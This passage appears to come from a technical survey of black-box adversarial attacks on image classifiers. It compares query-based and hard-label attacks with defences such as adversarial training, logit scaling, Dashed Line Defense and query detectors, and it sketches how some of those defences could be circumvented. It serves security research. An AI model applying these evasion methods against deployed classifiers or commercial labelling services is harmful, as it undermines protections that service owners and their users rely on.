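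Both improvements come from priors, which can only help so much because the rule for combining estimates requires independent errors. A surrogate's gradient hardly changes between two nearby points, so its error is nearly the same at both. If its similarity to the true normal is 0.2, it can get the attacker to a perturbation about five times the minimum length, but using it again helps little. The rest of the reduction has to come from queries. In the untargeted attacks on Inception-v4, PARS-OPT reached a perturbation length of 4.41 after 4,000 queries, and the last 2,000 of its 10,000 queries shortened the perturbation by only 7%. ARS-OPT with small-picture directions was at 10.38 after 4,000 queries and still improved by 19% over the last 2,000.

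A smaller search space also leaves a permanent error. If a subspace has a sixteenth of the dimensions and contains half of the normal's length, as in the QEBA experiments, the perturbation on a flat boundary can never become shorter than twice the minimum. With 10,000 one-bit answers on a 224-by-224 image, the formula still gives a shorter perturbation in the subspace, 3.1 times the minimum compared with 5.0 times in the whole space. The whole space becomes the better choice only after about 59,000 answers, far more than most experiments allow.

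Some models remain much harder to attack. Against a large CLIP model, untargeted ARS-OPT had a mean perturbation norm of 24.0 after 10,000 queries, compared with 35.7 for Sign-OPT and 8.4 for PARS-OPT with two surrogates. Xu and colleagues count an attack as successful if the norm is below √(0.001d), which is 12.3 for a 224-by-224 image. PARS-OPT met that standard on 78.8% of images. But 12.3 is more than 14 times the median norm that HSJA had reached on a ResNet-50 in 2019. The team compared its attacks only with 13 other black-box attacks, so the results rank the attacks but don't show how close any came to the smallest perturbation.

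### A bad starting point

A targeted attacker can refine a perturbation only after finding an input that the model assigns to the chosen class. HSJA starts from a random image of that class. Chen and colleagues warn that this may trap the attack in a bad local minimum, and leave finding better starting points to future work.

*GuidedRay* examines the problem for l-infinity attacks that search over sign vectors, as RayS does. These attacks can't always start from a picture of the target class. The attacker subtracts the original from that picture and keeps only the signs of the differences, and moving along the resulting sign vector may never lead to the target class. In a test with 5,000 ImageNet images, the researchers tried 200 distances along each vector. Vectors made from pictures of the target class led to it in only 10.1% of cases, compared with 0.5% for vectors made from pictures of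 other classes.

The GuidedRay attack therefore generates many candidates from one picture of the target class. It adds noise to the picture, rotates it, crops it or changes its colours, then turns each version into a sign vector and tests it with a single query. Once a vector reaches the target class, the attack switches to RayS's block-flipping search. On CIFAR10, a set of 200 dissimilar candidates contained at least one usable vector in 98% of trials, compared with 73% for a set of 200 similar ones.

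On ImageNet, the attack found a usable starting vector for 42.0% of images within 10,000 queries. In the main test, which allowed 5,000 queries and an l-infinity limit of 0.2, it succeeded on 40.2%. The query budgets differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most attacks with a usable start succeeded and that most failures happened before refinement began. With ten pictures of the target class instead of one, the figures rose to 75.1% and 71.4%. RayS, which starts from a vector of all +1, never reached the target class on ImageNet.

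Two things limit what we can conclude about small perturbations. A limit of 0.2 lets every colour value change by 51 levels out of 255, which is plainly visible. The restriction to sign vectors also creates part of the difficulty. HSJA received the same picture of the target class and could start from it without a search. But a valid starting point is not necessarily a good one, since HSJA succeeded on only 35.5% of the ImageNet images.

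### Curved boundaries

The flat-boundary calculation works better for untargeted attacks than for targeted ones. Sun estimated the boundary's curvature during attacks by fitting circles to it in the plane of each search. A curvature of 1 means that the boundary's radius of curvature equals the length of the current perturbation. For an ordinary ImageNet classifier, typical values lay between 0.4 and 1.1 in untargeted attacks and between 9 and 26 in targeted attacks, where the radius was therefore at most a ninth of the perturbation's length. These values are converted from the logarithms that Sun reports. GeoDA's convergence theorem requires a radius longer than the smallest perturbation, and a targeted attack whose perturbation is near its minimum length would violate that condition by a wide margin.

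Curvature of this size does little harm to the gradient estimate, because HSJA's test steps are so short. If the curvature is 26 in these units and no greater in other directions, QEBA's bound implies that it lowers an estimate's similarity by at most about 0.1%. Curvature does more harm when the attacker uses the estimate to take a step hundreds or thousands of times longer. By the end of that step, the normal may point in a very different direction, and the attack may have passed all the way through the target region.

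*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* likewise attributes the failure of flat approximations to narrow, sharply curved regions. Its experiments compare attacks on a ResNet-50 using SSIM, a visual similarity score that equals 1 for identical pictures. In targeted attacks on ImageNet, HSJA's score rose from 0.449 after 1,000 queries to 0.726 after 10,000. The score of CGBA, which follows a semicircle to the boundary, fell from 0.373 to 0.326. CGBA-H, the version for curved boundaries, rose from 0.506 to 0.634, so it led at first but finished behind HSJA. Each step along CGBA's semicircle shortens the perturbation in the l2 norm, so its falling score also shows that a shorter perturbation is not always less visible.

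But curvature doesn't explain everything. Sun found that ordinary classifiers have more sharply curved boundaries than hardened ones, yet attackers can fool the ordinary ones with smaller perturbations. In untargeted attacks, by contrast, the boundaries are flatter than in targeted ones, and most attacks converge faster. Because of this second comparison, Sun warns against treating curvature as a simple indicator of how fast an attack will converge.

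### Local minima

On a curved boundary, an attack may also get stuck at a point where every small move lengthens the perturbation, even though a shorter one exists elsewhere.

Two pairs of attacks in Xu and colleagues' tests provide the best evidence that something other than estimation error limits attacks. Sign-OPT and ARS-OPT use the same kind of one-bit estimate. In targeted attacks on the Swin Transformer, Sign-OPT was barely improving by 20,000 queries, with a mean perturbation norm of 19.95, while ARS-OPT had reached 6.96. Prior-OPT and PARS-OPT, which shared the same two surrogates, reached 18.33 and 6.90. In each pair, at least 60% of the slower attack's remaining perturbation norm could therefore have been removed without better estimates. Momentum made the difference, though the experiment doesn't show whether it carried the search past local minima or just made better use of noisy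 estimates.

Taking the best step each round can also lead to a worse result later. Sun's attack can move to the point in the current plane that would be closest to the original if the boundary were circular, or it can turn only 75% of the way. The full move shortened the perturbation more in each round. In targeted attacks on ImageNet, it was also ahead after 250 queries, with a mean norm of 81.72 against 82.25, but behind after 1,000, with 64.23 against 62.78. Sun attributes this to local minima. The final difference is only about 2% on 100 pairs of images, so it is weak evidence, but it shows why choosing the best mix each round, as the combination rule does, may work poorly on a curved boundary.

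The white-box ensembles support the same conclusion, because they use exact gradients and still find shorter perturbations by restarting. A black-box attacker could restart too, but each new run would need thousands of queries, so the experiments above use a single long run per image.

### Refiners that estimate no gradient

Gradient estimates help refine a perturbation, but only if they take few queries. In 2019 results on ImageNet, HSJA, which estimates gradients, reached a median l2 norm of 0.84 in untargeted attacks and 10.95 in targeted ones after 20,000 queries. Boundary Attack, which doesn't estimate gradients, reached 2.71 and 40.92. OPT does estimate a gradient but uses many queries for each slope, and it did worse than Boundary Attack on both, at 5.26 and 53.78.

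Later attacks that don't estimate gradients have narrowed the gap. Evolutionary Attack draws random steps and adapts their spread. In both targeted and untargeted attacks, it beat HSJA on Inception-v4 but lost to it on the Swin Transformer. SurFree finished behind HSJA in every column of the table, although it started faster in untargeted attacks. Neither Evolutionary Attack nor SurFree matched ARS-OPT in any column.

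The comparison is fairer when both sides search a smaller space. AHA biases its random steps using the mean of its earlier queries, while QEBA estimates the normal as HSJA does. In untargeted attacks, QEBA's perturbations after 10,000 queries were less than half as long as AHA's, at 3.66 against 8.52 on Inception-v4 and 7.02 against 17.02 on the Swin Transformer. In targeted attacks after 20,000 queries, AHA's perturbations were slightly shorter than QEBA's on Inception-v4, at 8.12 against 9.25, but much longer on the transformer, at 13.72 against 8.91. Estimating the normal helped in three of the four cases, but choosing a smaller search space mattered more, reducing the perturbation from 11.65 with HSJA to 3.66 with QEBA in the untargeted attack on Inception-v4.

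Under the l-infinity norm, RayS is stronger evidence that attacks can do without gradient estimates. In *GuidedRay*'s untargeted tests on ImageNet, with a perturbation limit of 0.03, RayS succeeded on 93.4% of images within 5,000 queries and HSJA on 19.2%. As in the ADBA tests, the HSJA figure looks too low compared with HSJA's own 2019 results. But even by those results, RayS got within the limit faster. It had succeeded on 47.9% of images after 500 queries, whereas HSJA's median perturbation in 2019 was still 0.057, nearly twice the limit, after 1,000.

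We can learn little about the smallest perturbation from success within a fixed limit, though. In the 2019 tests, the median l-infinity norm of HSJA's perturbations kept falling, reaching 0.007 after 20,000 queries, less than a quarter of the limit RayS had to meet.

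## What happens when a model is hardened or its answers are disturbed?

The owner of a model can defend against these attacks in two ways. One is to train the model so that its decision boundary is further from ordinary inputs, which makes the smallest perturbation that changes its answer larger. The other is to disturb the model's answers so that an attacker needs more queries to estimate a gradient. This leaves the boundary and the original adversarial examples unchanged, so the defence lasts only until an attacker finds another way to locate them.

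### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples. In the version that Mądry and colleagues established, each training step first runs PGD to find a perturbation δ within the limit that makes the loss as high as possible. It then adjusts the model's parameters θ to lower the loss at that point. The aim is to find

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

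The three-coordinate classifier, with output z = 3x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 1, shows how adversarial training can increase robustness but reduce accuracy. At the input (0.5, 0.4, 0.6), the smallest l-infinity perturbation that reaches the boundary is 0.089. If training reduced the last two weights to zero, the output would be 3x₁ − 1 and the smallest perturbation would be 0.5/3, or 0.167. But the new classifier puts the input (0.5, 0.8, 0.2) in class A, whereas the old one put it in class B. If B is correct, the training that increased robustness at the first input has caused an error on the second, even without an attack. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) lists this loss of accuracy among the drawbacks of adversarial training, along with the computation it requires and its often poor protection against unfamiliar attacks.

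Adversarial training doesn't hide the gradient. SignHunter came within about 1.5 percentage points of white-box PGD on the hardened CIFAR10 model in the 2019 tests.

Liu and colleagues published hard-label results on newer models in 2026. The table shows success rates with at most 1,000 queries, on 200 images per row.

| Target | HSJA | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50, ImageNet | 20.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
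| Large CLIP model, ObjectNet | 25.0% | 51.0% | 61.0% | 78.5% |
| Hardened WideResNet, ImageNet | 10.5% | 44.5% | 45.0% | 48.5% |
| Hardened WideResNet, CIFAR10 | 4.5% | 20.5% | 20.0% | 21.0% |

The networks and images differ between rows, so the table is better for comparing attacks than models. DPAttack led ADBA by 17.5 percentage points on CLIP but by only 1 to 3.5 points on the hardened models. We would expect a smaller lead if many images had no adversarial example within the limit, because a better search would not help on those images. The CLIP model mainly slowed the attacks. With 30,000 queries, DPAttack succeeded on 99.5% of the CLIP images and ADBA on 99.0%.

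Liu and colleagues also tested four commercial image-labelling services with an l-infinity limit of 0.05. DPAttack succeeded on 75% to 100% of images, depending on the service, and ADBA on 33% to 83%. Successful DPAttack runs took a median of 21 to 23 queries. Such services choose from many overlapping labels, so some successful attacks may have replaced one reasonable label with another.

### Noise in the answers

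The simplest way to disturb answers is to add random noise. Dividing by the step size δ magnifies this noise, as it does rounding errors in the scores. Noise of size s can change a measured slope by up to 2s/δ. In the three-coordinate example, the slope of the loss along x₁ is −3. With s = 0.02 and δ = 0.01, the attacker may measure anything from −7 to 1. Increasing δ to 0.1 narrows the range to between −3.4 and −2.6, but on a real network the longer step would also add error from curvature.

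The attacker can also compensate for noise by measuring more directions. Let R be the typical error in a measured slope divided by the typical slope. If the errors are independent, noise divides the estimate's cosine similarity to the gradient by √(1 + R²). By the square-root law, the attacker then needs 1 + R² times as many directions to restore the original similarity, or 101 times as many when R = 10.

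Noise flips a one-bit answer when it outweighs the real change in the loss. Javeri and colleagues prove that, for random Gaussian directions, two gradients at an angle θ disagree with probability θ/π about whether the loss rises. Gaussian noise has the same effect as tilting the gradient by an angle of arctan(R), so it flips a fraction arctan(R)/π of the answers, or 25% for R = 1 and 47% for R = 10. Most of the flips affect directions with small slopes, which matter least, so with R = 1 the estimate still keeps 71% of its similarity to the true gradient.

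Noise in the scores affects a hard-label attacker only if it changes the top class. Noise in the input can disrupt these attacks because they work so close to the boundary. Suppose the model's owner adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every colour value before classifying the picture. This moves the picture about 0.01 towards or away from the boundary. For a 224-by-224 image and a starting distance of 30, HSJA's test steps move it only about 0.0000005 in that direction, so the answers are almost completely random. The attacker would need test steps about 4 long to match the noise.

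Such noise also affects honest users. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, found that it lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet by 0.9 percentage points. The noise also gave little protection against some score-based attacks. NES still succeeded on 97.0% of images and Square Attack on 85.9%.

### Random Logit Scaling

Dashtbani and colleagues propose a defence that disturbs the scores without changing the predicted class. A classifier's last layer computes one number for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Random Logit Scaling multiplies all the logits by one positive random number m, and draws a new m for every query. For any two classes, the new probabilities satisfy

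p′ᵢ / p′ⱼ = (pᵢ / pⱼ)^m

The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. But if the model gives "bagel" a probability of 0.6 and "doughnut" 0.4, the user sees 0.55 for "bagel" when m = 0.5 and 0.98 when m = 10. An attacker who lowers the true probability to 0.59 can't distinguish that change from these swings. A random-search attack can also get stuck. If a small m makes one picture look unusually close to the boundary, the attack keeps that picture as its best and rejects later ones that are really closer.

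The team tested five attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, using a ResNet-50, an l-infinity limit of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries. The table shows success rates for two ranges of m.

| Attack | No defence | m from 0.5 to 10 | m from 0.5 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99.3% | 57.8% | 56.9% |
| Bandit attack | 99.6% | 54.2% | 27.5% |
| Square Attack | 100% | 59.6% | 48.5% |
| SignHunter | 100% | 24.5% | 21.4% |
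| ZO-signSGD | 79.2% | 51.8% | 48.5% |

A larger perturbation limit weakened the protection considerably. At 0.1, Square Attack succeeded on 86.9% of images even with the wider range of m.

The defence makes the reported probabilities less reliable. Expected calibration error measures the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR10, it rose from 0.027 to 0.040 with the narrower range and to 0.0447 with the wider one. The network misclassifies 4.47% of images, so a model with the same error rate that always reported complete certainty would also have a calibration error of 0.0447. Most values of m in the wider range are in the hundreds, so in practice the defence withholds the scores.

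Dashtbani and colleagues tested an attacker who knows about the defence and averages several answers to the same query. Against the narrower range on CIFAR10, Square Attack's success rate rose from 40.5% without averaging to 55.5% with ten answers per picture. In a further test with a hundred answers per picture, the rate reached 74.1%.

Averaging is a crude way to use this knowledge, though. The formula above implies that m multiplies the logarithm of every probability ratio, so dividing one such logarithm by another cancels m. For probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, log(0.6/0.3)/log(0.6/0.1) is 0.39 whatever m is. This quotient falls to zero as the second class's probability approaches the first's, so an attacker could minimise it instead of the margin. Very large values of m might prevent this by making small probabilities round to zero, but the team didn't test such an attack.

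### Dashed Line Defense

Other defences change the scores by a fixed rule, so the same query always gets the same answer and averaging doesn't help. AAA (Adversarial Attack on Attackers), a defence from 2022, alters the margin between the top two classes. Its linear version divides the margins into intervals and reverses their order within each interval, so a picture closer to the boundary usually looks further away. But an attacker can look for larger margins instead of smaller ones. Fu and colleagues modified Square Attack to reverse direction whenever it stops making progress. This reduced the accuracy of a WideResNet-50 protected by the linear version from 73.4% to 22.2%.

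Their own Dashed Line Defense is meant to mislead an attacker in both directions. It divides each interval of length τ into narrow strips and alternates between two rules. If the interval starts at b and the true margin is r above b, the margin that the attacker sees is

b + hτ + (1 − h)r in a high strip, or b + hτ − hr in a low strip

where h is a setting between 0 and 1. In the high strips, the margin shown falls as the true margin falls, and in the low strips it rises. With τ = 6 and h = 0.3, as in the experiments, some margins in the interval from 0 to 6 become:

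| True margin | Strip | Margin shown |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | low | 0.30 |
| 4.9 | high | 5.23 |
| 4.0 | low | 0.60 |
| 3.8 | low | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | high | 2.50 |

An attacker who lowers the true margin from 4.9 to 4.0 sees a large drop and accepts the change. After that, every picture closer to the boundary looks worse until one fools the model. A picture with a true margin of 5.0 looks better, so the attacker accepts it and moves farther from the boundary.

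Fu and colleagues prove a limit on how often ordinary random search can succeed against a version that chooses the high rule at random with probability p. If the starting margin is at least τ and every step changes the margin by less than ε, the attack succeeds with probability at most p^⌊(τ−ε)/ε⌋, however many queries it makes. For τ = 6, ε = 1 and p = 0.5, this limit is about 3%. Square Attack still succeeded on 29.8% of images against this version on the WideResNet-50, probably because it takes large steps and some images start with smaller margins.

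The main experiments used the deterministic version. They tested Square Attack with four tactics, allowing at most 2,500 queries and an l-infinity limit of 0.05. The table shows the WideResNet-50's accuracy after the attack on 1,000 ImageNet images that it had originally classified correctly. Simulated annealing, the third tactic, sometimes accepts a worse image to escape a local optimum.

| Attack tactic | No defence | AAA, linear | Dashed Line Defense |
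|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search | 1.6% | 73.4% | 72.3% |
| Accept worse pictures half the time | 36.4% | 70.8% | 64.8% |
| Simulated annealing | 58.1% | 61.9% | 60.9% |
| Reverse direction when stuck | 5.9% | 22.2% | 71.9% |

Annealing left 58.1% accuracy even without a defence, so it is a weak attack that makes little use of the scores. The 60.9% that Fu and colleagues treat as the worst case for their defence doesn't show how well the defence would work against an attacker who knew the rule.

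Such an attacker could undo it, because low strips always produce margins below the threshold b + hτ and high strips always produce margins above it. The attacker can therefore tell from the margin shown which rule applied. In the example, the threshold is 1.8, so a margin shown as 0.60 must come from a low strip, and the true margin is (1.8 − 0.6)/0.3 = 4.0. An attacker would need to know or estimate τ and h, but not where the strips lie. The team's tests didn't include this attack.

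They warn that, with their random version, an attacker can repeat a query until both possible answers appear and then use the larger one, which always comes from the high rule. They estimate that this takes five queries on average when p = 0.5, but the correct figure is three.

Dashed Line Defense never changes the predicted class, so it doesn't reduce accuracy. The team didn't measure calibration, but the defense can distort confidence substantially. With two classes, a true margin of 4.0 between logits means 98% confidence, but the user sees a margin of 0.60, which means 65%.

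### Gradient confusion

Gradient Confusion Defense, from Javeri and colleagues, uses the model's derivatives to mislead attackers. For each query, it computes how every logit changes with every input coordinate. It then looks for probabilities close to the true ones that would make the margin's gradient appear to point away from the true gradient. If this changes the top class, a correction restores the original. On ImageNet, the defence adjusts only 20 of the 1,000 probabilities before rescaling them all.

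The table shows success rates on 1,000 CIFAR10 images with a ResNet-18 and at most 1,000 queries. The sparse attack can change only a few pixels, but by any amount.

| Attack | No defence | Gradient confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, l-infinity | 99.4% | 30.7% |
| SignHunter, l-infinity | 99.0% | 14.5% |
| Bandit attack, l-infinity | 98.0% | 28.1% |
| Square Attack, l2 | 87.8% | 4.2% |
| Bandit attack, l2 | 82.7% | 0.9% |
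| Sparse attack | 79.8% | 38.6% |

The defence also worked on ImageNet, although AAA did better against Square Attack and SignHunter on a vision transformer. The defence doesn't reduce accuracy, but it adds about 15% to the time taken to answer a query. On ImageNet, the absolute changes in the probabilities added up to 0.58 on average, compared with 0.33 for Random Logit Scaling. The team had set a limit of 0.5, but the rescaling and the final correction can apparently push the total above it. They didn't report calibration error.

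Misaligned gradients don't fully explain why the defence works. During attacks on ten CIFAR10 images, the average angle between the true gradient and the one the attacker saw was about 25° to 28°, a cosine similarity of about 0.9, which is far higher than NES needed. By the θ/π rule, an angle of that size would make a random-search attacker misjudge only about 15% of small steps. The defence solves a new optimisation problem for every query, so jumps between its answers may harm the attack more than the misalignment does. The convergence theorem doesn't settle the question, because it only gives a looser upper bound on the gradient that remains after a given number of steps, which doesn't prove that the attack is slower.

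Javeri and colleagues tested two adaptive attacks on the vision transformer, but both were designed for other defences, and they tested none designed for gradient confusion. Averaging, which targets random defences, succeeded on 24.0% of images, and reversing direction, which targets AAA, succeeded on 30.1%. Both did worse than ordinary Square Attack, which had succeeded on 33.8%.

### Using the labels instead

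Random Logit Scaling, Dashed Line Defense and gradient confusion all leave the predicted class unchanged, so an attacker can ignore the scores and use a hard-label attack, which they do not affect. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that hard-label attacks need thousands of queries, while score-based attacks need dozens.

That is no longer true under the l-infinity norm. In tests by Liu and colleagues on an ordinary ResNet-50, ADBA succeeded on 93.5% of images within 1,000 queries, with a median of 97 queries for successful attacks. DPAttack's median was 36. Square Attack, with a limit of 10,000 queries, succeeded on only 48.5% of images against Random Logit Scaling with the wider range. Disturbing the scores helps more when an attacker wants a small l2 perturbation, because hard-label attacks still need thousands of queries to find one.

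### Gradient masking

A model can also look robust because its gradients are useless, which researchers call gradient masking. Suppose the owner of the three-coordinate classifier rounds each input coordinate to the nearest 0.1 before classification. Between rounding points, the output doesn't change, so the exact gradient is zero and white-box PGD doesn't move the input. But the boundary is no further away than before. Raising x₁ from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the loss by 0.3, so a finite difference with δ = 0.1 recovers the true slope of −3.

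Query-based estimates can expose masked gradients because they measure how the output changes over a real distance. Uesato and colleagues used SPSA this way in 2018 and reduced the accuracy of several recently proposed defences to near zero. A white-box attacker has all the information a black-box attacker has and more, so if a query-based attack does clearly better than a white-box one under the same limit, masked gradients are a likely reason. SignHunter did slightly worse than PGD on the hardened CIFAR10 model, so that test gave no sign of masking.

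The absence of such a sign doesn't prove that a model is robust, because a defence can disturb both kinds of attack. The score-altering defences would distort SPSA's gradient estimates too. An evaluator can test one of these defences by removing it and attacking the underlying model with exact gradients. Any adversarial example found this way also fools the defended model, because both models assign the same labels.

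### Detecting similar queries

A service can also look for the nearly identical queries that gradient estimation requires, since ordinary users mostly send different pictures. A query detector stores features of recent queries and compares each new query with them. If a new query is too similar to an earlier one, the service can reject it or ban the account. Detection can also work against hard-label attacks.

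Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, showed that catching more attacks means accepting more false alarms. In their simplest model, the detector rounds every coordinate to the nearest whole number and raises an alarm if two queries round to the same values. The attacker adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation β to each coordinate of a picture. Let P be the probability that this moves at least one coordinate by more than 0.5, and let a be the false-alarm rate. Then

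detection rate ≤ 1 − P(1 − a)

Reducing false alarms or increasing β lowers this limit on the detection rate. For 3,072 coordinates and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detection rate is at most 99.8% when β = 0.1, but at most 8% when β = 0.15. The formula that Hooda and colleagues print gives a much weaker limit, because it replaces P with the probability that every coordinate moves by more than 0.5.

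They also prove a limit for detectors that compare features by distance. This limit falls well below 100% only if the attacker's noise is longer than the average distance between two unrelated pictures. That distance is far longer than the test steps of NES or HSJA, so the theorem shows which factors matter but doesn't predict how well a detector works in practice.

The team tested two detectors, using up to a million ordinary pictures to measure false alarms. Blacklight rounds pixel values coarsely and compares hashes of overlapping stretches of the picture, while PIHA compares patterns of hue in a blurred copy. In every test, detecting more attack queries meant more false alarms, and this trade-off worsened as β increased. On ImageNet, both detectors did poorly once β was above 0.01. An attacker can therefore avoid detection by taking longer test steps, but curvature then makes the gradient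 estimate less accurate. Liu and colleagues, among others, have since defeated some detectors of this kind.
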